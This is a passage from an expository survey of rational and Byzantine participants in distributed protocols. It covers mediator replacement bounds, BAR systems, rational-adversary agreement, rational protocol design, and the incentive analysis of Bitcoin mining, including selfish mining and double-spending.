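(k,t)-robustness is stronger than k-resilience and t-immunity together, because Byzantine participants may help the colluders. Suppose several people own an account from which any two of them can move money, and the protocol is to leave the money there. Neither a rational owner nor a Byzantine owner can take the money alone, so the protocol is 1-resilient and 1-immune. But if the Byzantine owner signs a blank transfer and gives it to a rational one, the rational owner can add a second signature and take everything, so the protocol is not (1,1)-robust. To prevent this, a transfer must require more than k + t signatures.

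### Replacing a trusted mediator

Many tasks are easy with a mediator, a trusted party that collects everyone's inputs and tells each participant what to do. Abraham and colleagues ask when a protocol that is (k,t)-robust with a mediator can be replaced by an equally robust one in which participants only exchange messages. The 2006 paper gave most of the protocols, and Abraham and colleagues later improved some and proved matching limits.

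| Number of participants | Minimum for k = 2, t = 1 | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | 10 | nothing |
| n > 2k + 3t | 8 | known payoffs and a punishment |
| n > 2k + 2t | 7 | a broadcast channel |
| n > k + 3t | 6 | cryptography |
| n > k + t | 4 | cryptography and a trusted list of everyone's public keys |

The last three rows allow a participant to gain up to a small amount ε by deviating. In each row, if n is any smaller, there are games in which a mediator works but the participants can't replace it with the same tools.

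The first two bounds depend on how many false messages the participants can cope with. Suppose the result is hidden in a polynomial, as in Shamir's scheme, and each participant holds one point on it. With k = 2 and t = 1, three participants may pool their points, so recovering the polynomial must require at least four points. The same three may also announce false points.

With ten participants, seven announced points are still correct. A wrong polynomial of the same degree shares at most three points with the right one, so even if it also fits all three false points, it fits at most six. The right polynomial is therefore the only one that fits at least seven, so everyone can identify it.

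If two of eight participants collude and another is Byzantine, as few as five points may be correct, while a wrong polynomial could fit six. Participants therefore accept a polynomial only if it fits at least seven points. One Byzantine participant can't prevent them from accepting the correct polynomial, but if both colluders lie, no polynomial fits seven points and everyone stops. As in Gordon and Katz's protocol, fake results hide which round gives the real one, so colluders who lie risk ending the protocol before they have learned anything.

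The threat to stop deters colluders only if stopping hurts them. Abraham and colleagues call such a threat a punishment strategy. If the other participants use it, every deviator gets less than it would have got by complying, whatever it does next. When everyone wants the same secret, stopping is a punishment. Other games may not have a punishment strategy, and punishing may also hurt the participants who do it. Abraham and colleagues believe that their protocols also work as sequential equilibria if the punishment is itself an equilibrium, but say they have not checked this carefully.

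Below the first bound, a protocol with a fixed maximum length doesn't work in general, even if a punishment is available. Such a protocol must have a last round in which someone still doesn't know the result. Another participant can send misleading messages from that round on, when it is too late for the others to punish the deviation. Abraham and colleagues point out that this invalidates an earlier construction by the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath, which always ended within a fixed number of rounds.

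Protection against large coalitions can leave a protocol exposed to malicious participants. The 2006 paper gives a secret-sharing protocol in which all n shares are needed to recover the secret. It withstands coalitions of up to n − 1 rational participants because even n − 1 shares don't reveal whether the current round is real. But because every share is needed, a single Byzantine participant can prevent everyone from learning the secret.

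*Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, by Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, gives a protocol that computes a function of private inputs when every participant is either rational or controlled by one adversary. With ten participants, it takes five shares to recover the result, and the adversary may control three participants. If the adversary controlled four, it could give their shares to a rational participant, who could then recover the result and would have no reason to continue. The adversary can't learn more about the inputs than the result implies, but it can still make everyone stop before they learn the result.

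All these bounds assume that messages arrive within a known round. Halpern thinks the internet is better described as asynchronous, meaning that messages may take arbitrarily long. A participant then can't tell whether another is silent or just slow. Geffner and Halpern prove in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that replacing a mediator in this setting requires more than 4(k + t) participants in general. For k = 2 and t = 1, the minimum rises from 10 to 13.

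### Why costly messages rule out robustness

The mediator results also assume that messages don't affect payoffs. If sending a message costs anything at all, no useful protocol can be (1,1)-robust, provided that it has to work even if any one node crashes. Clement and colleagues proved this in *A Theory of BAR Games*. Their argument takes five steps:

1. A useful protocol requires some communication, so some node i must at some point send the first message, say to node j.
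2. Suppose j is Byzantine and never sends anything or reacts to anything.
3. Let i follow the protocol except that it sends nothing to j. The other nodes see exactly what they would have seen otherwise, because j never tells them what it received.
4. The outcome is therefore the same, but i has saved the cost of its messages to j.
5. Node i has gained by deviating, given what j does. A (1,1)-robust protocol must rule out such gains for every possible behaviour of j, so this protocol is not (1,1)-robust.

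Adding more nodes doesn't help, and neither does making the result more valuable, because i gets the result either way. If sending messages doesn't reduce a node's utility, the problem disappears, and the Dolev–Strong protocol is (k,t)-robust as well as an equilibrium.

In *Regret-freedom isn't free*, Wong, Levy and colleagues extend the proof and consider rational nodes that know which nodes are Byzantine but not what those nodes will do. The only possible equilibria then exclude the Byzantine nodes completely. Even these fail if a Byzantine node can reward a message by more than the message costs, because it may reward only nodes that contact it despite the exclusion.

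There is still no useful equilibrium if rational nodes know that Byzantine nodes will crash at the start but don't know which nodes are Byzantine. A node that sends a message to a crashed node would have had a higher payoff by not sending it, and no protocol can identify those messages in advance.

### What nodes expect from Byzantine nodes

Wong and colleagues compare the requirement to buying car insurance. If nobody steals your car, you would have been better off without the insurance. If you meet an eccentric millionaire who gives $1,000,000 to people without insurance, you would regret buying it even more. No choice is best in every case, but people still buy insurance because they don't expect to avoid all regret.

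A designer can likewise require only that complying be a node's best choice given what it expects. Suppose ten nodes can each contribute to a task, and contributing lowers a node's payoff by c. If at least eight contribute, the task succeeds and every node gains g. Up to two nodes may be Byzantine. If all rational nodes are supposed to contribute, one node's contribution changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other nine fail to contribute.

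| What a node expects | When contributing is best |
|---|---|
| It must never regret its choice | never |
| Each other node fails with probability 10% | g is above 5.8c |
| Each other node fails with probability 1% | g is above about 300c |
| Each other node fails with probability 0.1% | g is above about 28,000c |
| Byzantine nodes do whatever is worst for it | g is above c |

An equilibrium that leaves no node with regrets protects against any behaviour by up to t Byzantine nodes, when such an equilibrium is possible. But a node held to this standard can't commit to contributing, because its effort is wasted whenever everyone else contributes. Since sending messages usually uses resources, most real protocols would have no equilibrium that meets the standard.

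If failures are assigned probabilities, contributing can be an equilibrium, but more reliable nodes have less reason to contribute. If g is 1,000c, nodes contribute when failures occur 1 per cent of the time but not when they occur 0.1 per cent of the time. They would contribute if the protocol required only eight of them to, but then one failure would make the task fail. The designer must also know what the nodes believe, and those beliefs may change. A node that learns that all the others are working will not contribute, much as an agent in Halpern and Vilaça's protocol can lie safely if it knows who has crashed.

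A node that expects the worst assumes that two nodes will be silent and that its own contribution is therefore essential. This makes compliance easy to sustain, and the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities. But the equilibrium depends on the nodes' pessimism. If g is 1,000c and a node comes to believe the 0.1 per cent figure, it stops contributing. Abraham and colleagues warn in their survey that when Byzantine nodes behave in ways that rational nodes didn't expect, the rational nodes' strategy may be very far from the best response.

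Wong and colleagues apply worst-case expectations to a repeated version of such a task. In each round, a node chooses which other nodes to message, and it benefits if enough nodes message it. It stops messaging any node that has failed to message it, and it stops messaging all nodes once more than t have failed to do so. An omission can therefore spread until the whole system stops.

Suppose up to two of ten nodes are Byzantine. A node needs messages from seven others, and it values each round at 90 per cent of the one before. If everyone complies, it incurs the cost of sending nine messages and receiving nine in each round. The protocol is a worst-case equilibrium if each round is worth at least 20.1 times the cost of one message.

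Members of a coalition can also agree not to send each other messages in this game, since a node usually receives more messages than it needs and each one it receives has a cost. But Byzantine nodes may also send nothing to one of these members, which then misses its benefit for that round. With the numbers above, Wong and colleagues' condition for resisting coalitions of three requires the benefit of each round to be at least 24 times the cost of a message.

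A designer can also choose to prepare for only the kinds of irrational behaviour that are likely to occur. Abraham and colleagues give the example of systems where people pay for services with virtual money. Some people will hoard the money and others will provide services for free, and a designer can study the effects of both. This is like designing a protocol to tolerate crashes but not arbitrary faults, and it leaves the system vulnerable to participants who behave in other ways.

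### The price of malice

Fear of malicious participants can reduce payoffs even when none are present. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer introduced the "price of malice" to measure the effect of malicious participants on selfish ones, and applied it to a game in which computer owners decide whether to pay for protection against a virus. As Abraham and colleagues explain, the measure compares the best that selfish participants can do with and without malicious ones.

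Suppose computers A, B and C form a chain, with B in the middle. A virus starts at one of them at random and spreads between unprotected neighbours. Protection costs 1 and infection costs 2. If all three owners are known to be selfish, the best equilibrium is for only B to buy protection. A and C are then each infected with probability 1/3 and lose 2/3 on average, which is less than the cost of protection. B pays 1 for protection but would lose 2 without it, because the virus would reach B from any starting point. The average loss across all three is 7/9, or about 0.78.

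Now suppose that one owner may be malicious and falsely claim to have protection. If A relies on B and B is lying, A loses 2, so an owner who expects the worst buys protection. All three owners reason this way. Even if the others say they are protected, one may be lying, and an unprotected owner next to the liar is infected with probability 2/3, for an expected loss of 4/3. Each owner therefore pays 1, about 29 per cent more than the earlier average loss, whether or not anyone is malicious.

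### Systems for Byzantine and rational nodes

Several working systems rely on worst-case expectations. Aiyer and colleagues built one of them, the backup service BAR-B, and introduced the Byzantine–altruistic–rational model for it. They had in mind groups of 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations. Their limit of (n − 2)/3 allows up to 9, 166 and 16 Byzantine members respectively, counting anyone who colludes.

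The limit offers little protection if one person can join under many names, so a trusted authority decides who may join and gives each member one identity. This also makes punishment more effective, because a member who is caught can't return under a new name.

A node that stores a file signs a promise that includes a short fingerprint of the file, so a signed reply with the wrong data proves misbehaviour. But a node may also be allowed to report that it has waited too long instead of forwarding a request, and nobody can prove such a report false. Aiyer and colleagues therefore balance the resources the two messages require, so that a node gains nothing by sending the less helpful one.

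The prototype handled 15 requests per second in the replicated part of the system, which all nodes run together. It backed up 100 megabytes of data to ten nodes in under four minutes and guaranteed that the owner could recover the data even if three of those nodes failed.

*BAR Gossip*, by Li, Clement and colleagues, applies the same model to live video and other data streams. In a gossip protocol, nodes repeatedly pick partners and exchange the pieces of data each is missing. A selfish node could choose only the partners that suit it. BAR Gossip therefore assigns partners by a pseudo-random rule, and other nodes can check that a node has followed it.

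Such strict rules have drawbacks. Abraham and colleagues note in their survey that BAR-B and BAR Gossip can't let members come and go freely, and that they make nodes send useless data to balance the load. FlightPath, a later streaming system by some of the same researchers, gives nodes more freedom because it guarantees only that a rational node can't improve its payoff by more than 10 per cent by deviating. This weaker guarantee allows FlightPath to let members join and leave, limit how much they must upload, and still deliver a nearly uninterrupted stream.

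A node that values the stream at 100 could therefore gain up to 10 by deviating. The guarantee covers only nodes that deviate alone.

### The case for honest participants

These systems are meant to work even if no node is honest, but the survey argues that designers should make use of honest participants where they exist. It cites research on cooperation in which some people punish defectors even though doing so leaves them worse off. A purely rational participant wouldn't do this, but if enough others will, defectors no longer gain by defecting, so hardly anyone has to be punished.

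Honest participants can also help sustain cooperation in the last exchange before a node leaves. The node then has no future rewards to lose, and backward induction could otherwise undo cooperation in earlier exchanges too. Wong and Alvisi, in *It’s on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments*, model this last exchange, allowing for Byzantine nodes and lost messages, and show that honest participants are both necessary and sufficient for cooperation in it.

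Honest nodes can influence what rational ones do. Suppose that in the last exchange, sending data lowers a node's payoff by 1. An honest partner will then send back data that raises the payoff by 5, while a rational partner will send nothing. The node does better by sending if more than 20 per cent of potential partners are honest. It doesn't need to know which partners are honest, but the designer again has to estimate how many are.

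Martin uses honest nodes to improve performance without relying on them for correctness. His protocol specifies what honest nodes should do and a set of alternatives that rational nodes may choose from. He requires that a rational node always has a best strategy within that set, and that the protocol still works whichever alternatives the rational nodes choose.

He applies this to reliable broadcast. Each node reports whether its computer is busy or idle, and idle nodes take over work from busy ones. In his model, work costs an idle computer a tenth of what it costs a busy one, so if an honest idle node takes over work that would cost a busy node 10, the total cost falls to 1. A rational node may always claim to be busy, and no one can check. If all rational nodes do this, the savings disappear, but the broadcast still works with up to f Byzantine nodes if there are at least f + 3 nodes in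 total.

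## Treating the attacker, not each participant, as rational

Cryptographers usually assume that participants are honest until an attacker takes them over, and that one attacker controls all the corrupted participants. They normally let this attacker do anything. The work in this section keeps the single attacker but assumes it has known aims and chooses the attack that best serves them. This model suits a company that runs all the servers itself and worries about intruders. It also covers participants who have already agreed to act as one.

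### Agreement with a known attacker

*Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (Groce, Katz and colleagues, 2012) studies participants who each start with a bit, 0 or 1. All honest participants must output the same bit, and if they all started with the same bit, they must output that bit. The attacker cares only about whether the honest participants agree on 0, agree on 1, or disagree.

Consensus is impossible against an arbitrary attacker once half of the participants are corrupted. Suppose five of ten participants start with 0 and five with 1. If the attacker controls the first five and makes them follow the protocol, the honest five all started with 1, so they must output 1. If it controls the other five instead, the honest ones must output 0. If it controls nobody, everyone sees the same messages as in the first two cases, so each group outputs the bit it started with and the two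 groups disagree.

Now suppose the designer knows that the attacker likes disagreement best, then 1, then 0. The participants also have a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone. The protocol has two steps:

1. Everyone broadcasts their bit.
2. If all the bits are the same, everyone outputs that bit. Otherwise everyone outputs 0.

The channel makes disagreement impossible, so the attacker can only choose between 0 and 1.

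| Honest participants start with | What the attacker can bring about | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 1, or 0 if it broadcasts a 0 | 1 |
| all 0 | only 0 | 0 |
| some of each | only 0 | 0 |

The result is correct in every row, even if nine of the ten participants are corrupted. The attacker could force a wrong answer in the first row, but doing so would give it the outcome it likes least.

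An attacker that prefers 0 to 1 breaks the protocol with a single corrupted participant. It broadcasts a 0, and nine honest participants output 0 even though they all started with 1. If the designer made 1 the default instead, an attacker that prefers 1 could do the same in reverse.

Groce and colleagues prove that a protocol can tolerate any number of corrupted participants, even without a broadcast channel, if its designer knows the attacker's full ranking of outcomes. If disagreement isn't the attacker's favourite outcome, participants can send their bits to one another. If it is, they use a weaker form of broadcast in which the honest participants either all receive the same value or all learn that the broadcast failed. After a failure, the honest participants output the bit the attacker likes least.

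A designer with less information can tolerate fewer corrupted participants. The table gives the largest number the designer can tolerate out of ten when the participants have no trusted list of public keys. The last column covers the case where one participant sends a bit and the others must all output it.

| What the designer knows | Agreement | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Only that disagreement is the attacker's favourite | 3 | 3 |
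| Only that disagreement is its least favourite | 4 | 9 |
| The full ranking | 9 | 9 |

A very simple protocol achieves the 9 in the third row. The sender sends its bit to everyone, and each participant outputs the bit it receives. A corrupted sender could send different bits to different participants, but that would only cause the disagreement it wants to avoid.

Knowing what the attacker wants can also make a protocol faster. Yamashita and Yasunaga consider a "timid" attacker, which wants to break a broadcast but prefers not to get caught. Against this attacker, their protocol takes five rounds, however many participants are corrupted. With 50 corrupted participants, Dolev–Strong takes 51 rounds. If the attacker does not mind being caught, the new protocol is still secure but may take up to 55 rounds with the same number corrupted.

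### Secure parts, insecure whole

Agreement protocols are usually parts of larger systems, and an attacker may accept a bad outcome in one part to get a better one overall. Secure broadcast is enough for agreement against an arbitrary attacker that controls fewer than half of the participants, because everyone can broadcast their bit and output the majority. Groce and colleagues found that this construction can fail when the broadcasts are secure only against a rational attacker.

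Suppose the attacker most prefers agreement on 1, then agreement on 0, then disagreement. It controls two of five participants, and the other three, A, B and C, are honest and start with 0. In each broadcast, the attacker can change only the bit that one receiver of its choice gets. In a single broadcast from A, changing a bit would only cause disagreement, so the attacker doesn't interfere.

When all five broadcast, however, the attacker can change the bit A receives from B, the bit B receives from C, and the bit C receives from A. The two corrupted participants broadcast 1. Each honest participant then counts three 1s and two 0s, so all three output 1. The attacker gets the outcome it most prefers by causing disagreement in three broadcasts, each of which would have been safe if run alone.

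### A game between designer and attacker

*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) turned the approach into a general framework. The designer first publishes a protocol, which the honest participants will follow. The attacker studies it and then chooses an attack, including which participants to corrupt. The designer loses whatever the attacker gains, and so looks for the protocol that minimizes the attacker's maximum gain.

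Garay and colleagues decide what counts as a successful attack by comparing the protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party does the computation. They give the ideal version faults that let the attacker ask for extra information, which breaks privacy, or replace the result, which breaks correctness. The attacker earns the payoff for a fault only if the ideal version can't reproduce the effects of the attack on the real protocol without that fault. Suppose two people compute the sum of their salaries and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker earns nothing for learning the other salary, because it can subtract the controlled person's salary from the sum.

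If breaking privacy is worth $g_p$, breaking correctness is worth $g_c$ and each of t corruptions costs q, the attacker's payoff is

$$u_A = g_p\Pr[\text{privacy broken}]+g_c\Pr[\text{correctness broken}]-qt.$$

A protocol is attack-payoff secure if no attack on it earns more than the best attack on the ideal version without faults, apart from a negligible amount. With these payoffs, an attacker's best strategy against the ideal version is to corrupt nobody and get 0. The protocol is therefore secure if no attack makes a profit.

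Take ten participants who cost 3 each to corrupt. Their protocol always gives the correct result, but it protects their inputs only while fewer than five of them are corrupted. The attacker's payoff depends as follows on what the inputs are worth to it:

| Participants corrupted | Inputs worth 12 | Inputs worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −12 | −12 |
| 5 | −3 | 5 |
| 6 | −6 | 2 |

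The attacker does best to stay away if the inputs are worth 12, but corrupts five participants if they are worth 20. The protocol is secure as long as the inputs are worth less than 15, the price of corrupting half of the group. Garay and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists for any function, provided that the attacker must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. They replace the usual limit on how many participants the attacker may corrupt with an assumption about the price of corrupting them.

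The price of corrupting participants may be hard to estimate. If all ten run the same software and the attacker can buy a way into it for 6, the attacker can take over all of them and earn 12 − 6 = 6 in the case that looked safe. The framework allows a separate price for every set of participants, but Garay and colleagues use a fixed price per participant in their results.

A second protocol allows the attacker to corrupt participants while the protocol is running. It can also handle more valuable inputs if falsifying the result is worth little. With the same ten participants, the inputs can be worth 16 if a false result is worth less than 5.

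When both breaches are worth much more than the corruptions they require, some functions have no attack-payoff secure protocol. The designer can still look for the least bad one. For two parties, Garay and colleagues first let a secure computation split the result into two shares and pick one party at random. That party learns the result first, and the other learns it in the next round. A corrupted party can cheat by leaving as soon as it has the result, but this works only if it was picked, so the attacker's payoff is at most

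$$\tfrac12\min(g_p,g_c)-q.$$

With payoffs of 10 for privacy and 8 for correctness, and a corruption price of 3, the attacker can earn at most 1. For some functions, no protocol can lower this maximum. An equilibrium argument for the same protocol would show only that cheating is profitable, not how the protocol compares with the alternatives.

The framework also has a composition theorem. A designer can analyse a protocol as if it had a perfect broadcast channel, then replace the channel with a broadcast protocol that is secure against arbitrary attackers. This replacement doesn't noticeably raise the attacker's best payoff. If the replacement is secure only against rational attackers, as in the example with A, B and C, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the attacker's extra gain. Garay and colleagues argue that earlier rational protocols lack even the first guarantee, because those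 that assume an ideal channel would fail if a cryptographic one replaced it. They argue this by backward induction, much as Kol and Naor did for encryption that someone can eventually break.

### Bitcoin without an honest majority

In Bitcoin, miners compete to add blocks to the ledger by guessing solutions to a puzzle. Each guess uses electricity and succeeds with a small probability p. Miners build on the longest chain of blocks they have seen, and a miner whose block stays in the chain receives new bitcoins. Earlier proofs showed that the ledger is secure if honest miners have most of the computing power. In *But Why Does It Work?*, Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018) asked why Bitcoin had survived even though large groups of miners could have formed a majority and attacked it.

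In this model, the attacker wants only mining profit. It earns the block reward for each of its blocks that becomes permanent, converted into ordinary money, and pays for each mining attempt. The designer also wants the honest miners to make a profit, but loses an enormous amount if the ledger forks, meaning that different miners accept conflicting histories. One side's gain is therefore no longer always the other's loss.

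Leaving transaction fees aside, Badertscher and colleagues prove that no coalition of miners can do better than by following the mining rules, however much computing power it has. They call this strong attack-payoff security. The coalition may still use its control of the network to deliver its own blocks first. The proof relies on the fact that guesses cost money and that a miner who has found a block does best to publish it at once. Selfish mining, or withholding blocks, can raise a miner's share of all blocks, but it doesn't raise the payoff here because the payoff counts the number of blocks and the puzzle's difficulty never changes.

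This result doesn't explain why anyone mines at all. To explain that, Badertscher and colleagues use a stronger property, incentive compatibility, which also requires that the honest miners as a group can't do better with another protocol that still produces valid Bitcoin blocks. If each guess costs a miner 1 cent and one guess in 100,000 succeeds, finding a block costs $1,000 on average.

- If the reward is worth less than $1,000, honest miners do better to switch off their machines.
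- In the slides for the paper, Maurer, Badertscher and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does it Work?*, give a sufficient reward as the average cost of being the only miner to find a block in a round. This is $1,000/(1 − p)^{999}$ dollars, or about $1,010.
- The theorem in the paper also requires the reward to exceed the cost of a block multiplied by the number of miners, which here is $1 million.

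The gap between $1,000 and $1 million is large, and Badertscher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not be tight. A fall in the price of bitcoin could therefore make honest miners leave, even though the theorem about coalitions would still hold.

Transaction fees make some blocks worth more than others. If every miner always has enough high-fee transactions to fill a block up to a fixed maximum value, the earlier results still hold. Otherwise they can fail. Suppose only one transaction pays a fee, and only a corrupted miner has received it. That miner does best to keep the transaction secret until it finds a block, although the protocol requires miners to pass transactions on. If the fee is large and an honest miner has already collected it, a coalition with most of the computing power may prefer to rewrite the ledger and collect the fee itself. Badertscher and colleagues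 suggest fixing the total fees per block, so that no block is worth attacking for its fees.

They present their result as a fallback. If most of the computing power is honest, the ledger is secure whatever the attacker wants. If not, it is still secure as long as the attacker wants only mining profit and the conditions on fees hold. Without fees, the assumption about profit can replace the assumption of an honest majority.

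### When the attacker can spend coins twice

The payoffs in the 2018 analysis leave out double-spending, the most obvious reason to rewrite a ledger. An attacker with most of the computing power can pay for something, secretly build a longer chain that omits the payment, publish it and spend the same coins again. Ethereum Classic, a smaller cryptocurrency, suffered three such attacks in August 2020.

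Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (2021), first add a payoff for forking to the earlier model and find that the theorem still holds, which they regard as a flaw in the model. Suppose mining earns an attacker $1,000 a day and a fork would earn it $1 million. The attacker can also earn $1 million by mining honestly for another 1,000 days, and the model sets no fixed limit on how long it can continue. Since mining stays profitable forever, no fixed payoff from a fork can exceed what the attacker can eventually earn by mining, even after equipment costs.

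They therefore assume that mining eventually becomes unprofitable for the attacker, for example because it plans to leave. A large enough payoff from double-spending then makes an attack worthwhile. With figures for Ethereum Classic from February 2021, an attacker who stays for one week would lose money by buying machines at $3,000 each for an attack, and does better renting computing power. Over 40 weeks, buying is much more profitable. At a higher rental price, renting to mine honestly loses money, but renting a majority of the computing power to double-spend can still be profitable.

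The designer can respond by making users wait for more blocks before they treat a payment as final. The attacker must then keep up the attack for longer for the same gain from the fork. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas calculate how long an attack could last before it must lose money, and set the waiting period beyond that point. The calculation requires an upper limit on what a fork is worth, including any profit made outside the ledger. Gans and Halaburda (2023) are more pessimistic about cost as a deterrent. In *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, they show that an attacker with a majority can even have a negative cost of attack, because it also collects the block rewards on its chain if that chain wins.

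### One controller or many owners

A single attacker is a good model of an intruder or a mining pool whose operator controls all its machines. It is also easier to analyse than a game among all the participants. The designer and the attacker each move once, so the analyst doesn't have to ask whether participants would carry out their threats. The analyst also doesn't need a special definition of equilibrium for players with limited computing power, like the one Gradwohl and colleagues developed, because only the attack has to run efficiently.

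But the model can miss failures that nobody planned. Suppose ten machines each check a shared result. Skipping the check saves a machine 1, but if three or more skip it, the result is wrong and every machine loses 5. An attacker that controls all ten and bears their losses would let two of them skip, which saves 2 and does no harm. Letting a third skip would save 1 more but lose 50. An attacker with fewer machines would also stop at two, so under this model the result is always correct.

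Now suppose each machine has a different owner. If the others all check, an owner can save 1 by skipping. If all ten reason this way, the result is wrong and each ends up 4 worse off than if they had all checked. No owner can fix this alone, so everyone skipping is an equilibrium. This is the same problem as the lazy relaying in Dolev–Strong, and an analyst who considers only a single attacker won't find it.

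The Bitcoin analysis has a similar limitation, because it adds up the profits of all honest miners. A rule change that moved $10 from one honest miner to another would not change the total, but the first miner would object. Other analysts model the participants separately, as Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues do in their voting game. *Majority is Not Required* (2023) analyses double-spending by an attacker with less than half the computing power, in a game among many miners with one round per block.

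The assumption that a single attacker controls all malicious participants can also hide collusion. Lu (2022), in *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms*, points out that the usual security definitions treat these participants as if they were already colluding. Two online poker players who show each other their cards therefore don't violate the definitions, even though they are cheating the rest of the table. Lu uses rational protocol design to deter this. In the proposed protocol, players can pass on secret information only by sending invalid messages, and a blockchain fines anyone who does.

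## Block rewards: whether mining by the rules is an equilibrium

Badertscher and colleagues showed that no coalition gains by breaking Bitcoin's mining rules, assuming that the puzzle's difficulty never changes. Bitcoin actually adjusts the difficulty so that the network produces about the same number of blocks each day. In the long run, a miner's income therefore depends on its share of the blocks, and a large enough miner can raise its share by withholding some of the blocks it finds.

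### The original incentive claim

To make a block, a miner combines new transactions with a number it chooses and computes the block's hash, a random-looking string of bits that anyone can recompute. The block is valid if its hash starts with enough zeros. If not, the miner changes the number and tries again. Each additional required zero doubles the average number of tries. A block also contains the hash of the previous block, so anyone who alters an old block must redo the work for that block and all later ones.

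A miner with 10 per cent of the computing power finds about 10 per cent of the blocks. When two miners publish competing blocks at almost the same time, each of the others extends the one it received first until one branch becomes longer. The block on the shorter branch, called an orphan, earns nothing.

Nakamoto devotes one paragraph to whether miners will follow these rules. A greedy attacker with more computing power than all honest nodes combined could either take back past payments or mine new coins. Nakamoto argues that the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", because fraud would undermine the value of the attacker's own wealth.

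This argument compares only two uses of a majority. It doesn't cover a smaller miner, or one that makes valid blocks but publishes them late. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, found an equilibrium in which miners always extend the longest chain. But their model leaves out withholding blocks, as Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) point out in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*.

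### Selfish mining

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed how withholding can pay. They consider a pool, a group of miners who work together and share their rewards, with a fraction α of all computing power. Everyone else follows the rules. The pool does the following:

1. When it finds a block, it keeps the block secret and tries to find another on top of it.
2. If the others find a block while the pool has a lead of one, the pool immediately publishes its own. The two branches are now tied. The pool mines on its own block, and so does a fraction γ of the other miners' power, because the pool's block reached them first. The next block decides the race.
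3. If the pool gets two or more blocks ahead, it keeps mining in secret. Once the others reduce its lead to one, it has published its whole branch. The others switch to it because it is longer, and they lose every block they found since the split.
4. If the others find a block while the pool has no secret blocks, the pool accepts that block and starts again.

Suppose the pool has 30 per cent of the power and never gets its block to anyone first, so γ = 0. Starting from a single public chain, one of four things happens:

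| What happens | Probability | Pool's blocks | Others' blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others find the first block | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| The pool finds one, the others tie, and the pool wins the race | 0.063 | 2 | 0 |
| The pool finds one, the others tie, and the others win the race | 0.147 | 0 | 2 |
| The pool finds the first two | 0.09 | 2.75 on average | 0 |

In the last row, the pool starts with two blocks and finds another α/(1 − 2α) = 0.75 blocks on average before the others close the gap. Over all four cases, the pool gets 0.3735 blocks on average and the others get 0.994, so the pool's share is 27.3 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent it would have had by following the rules.

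Eyal and Sirer's general formula for the pool's share is

$$R=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\bigl(4\alpha+\gamma(1-2\alpha)\bigr)-\alpha^3}{1-\alpha\bigl(1+(2-\alpha)\alpha\bigr)}.$$

It gives these results:

| Pool's share of power | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 35% | 36.7% | 41.6% | 46.6% |
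| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Selfish mining pays when R is greater than α. Multiplying both sides by the denominator, dividing by α and collecting terms gives

$$(1-\alpha)^2\bigl(3\alpha-1+\gamma(1-2\alpha)\bigr)>0\;\iff\;\alpha>\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}.$$

The threshold is one third if no other miners build on the pool's block in a tie (γ = 0), one quarter if half of them do (γ = 1/2), and zero if they all do (γ = 1). Eyal and Sirer argue that a pool could bring γ close to 1 by adding many non-mining nodes that send out the pool's block as soon as they hear of a rival one. Eyal and Sirer therefore propose that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would fix γ at 1/2.

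Members of a selfish pool earn more as the pool grows. With γ = 0, a pool with 35 per cent of the power earns 5 per cent more than it would by following the rules, and one with 40 per cent earns 21 per cent more. Eyal and Sirer expect rational miners to keep joining until the pool has a majority. Miners who refuse to join on principle could prevent this, but with γ = 0 they would need about two thirds of the power, and Eyal and Sirer doubt that enough miners would refuse.

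### Difficulty, time and the coin's price

Withholding makes both the pool and the other miners lose some of the blocks they find, without helping the pool find more. The pool gains only if the others lose proportionally more. Suppose a pool has 35 per cent of the power and γ = 0. For every 1,000 blocks that miners find, about 752 stay on the chain, and 276 of those belong to the pool. The pool would have had 350 if it had followed the rules. Until the difficulty falls, selfish mining reduces its income by 21 per cent. *Catfish Effect Between Internal and External Attackers* (2019) cites work by Gervais that calls the strategy irrational in the short term for this reason.

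Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. Under this pool's strategy, the first 2,016 blocks take almost 19 days. The pool earns 739 of them, but it would have earned 939 in the same time by mining honestly. After the difficulty falls, it earns 739 blocks every two weeks instead of the 706 it would earn honestly. It needs about 12 more weeks of these 33-block gains to recover the 200 blocks it lost, even if nobody else adds or removes computing power.

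The attack's profit also depends on the coin's price. Once the difficulty has adjusted, the pool earns 4.7 per cent more coins than an honest miner of its size, so a price fall of 4.5 per cent caused by the attack would cancel the gain. Nakamoto's argument relies on this kind of loss, but a payoff measured in shares of blocks doesn't include it. Eyal and Sirer don't expect the price to fall to zero if one pool takes over, since that pool would want its coins to keep their value, but they believe that many users might leave.

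### Better deviations and smaller miners

Eyal and Sirer analysed only one way of withholding blocks. Sapirshtein and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal strategy against miners who follow the rules. With γ = 0, a miner with exactly a third of the power can earn 33.7 per cent of the blocks, whereas Eyal and Sirer's strategy would only break even. The improvement is also small for larger miners. For example, one with 47.5 per cent of the power earns 80.2 per cent of the blocks instead of 78.3 per cent.

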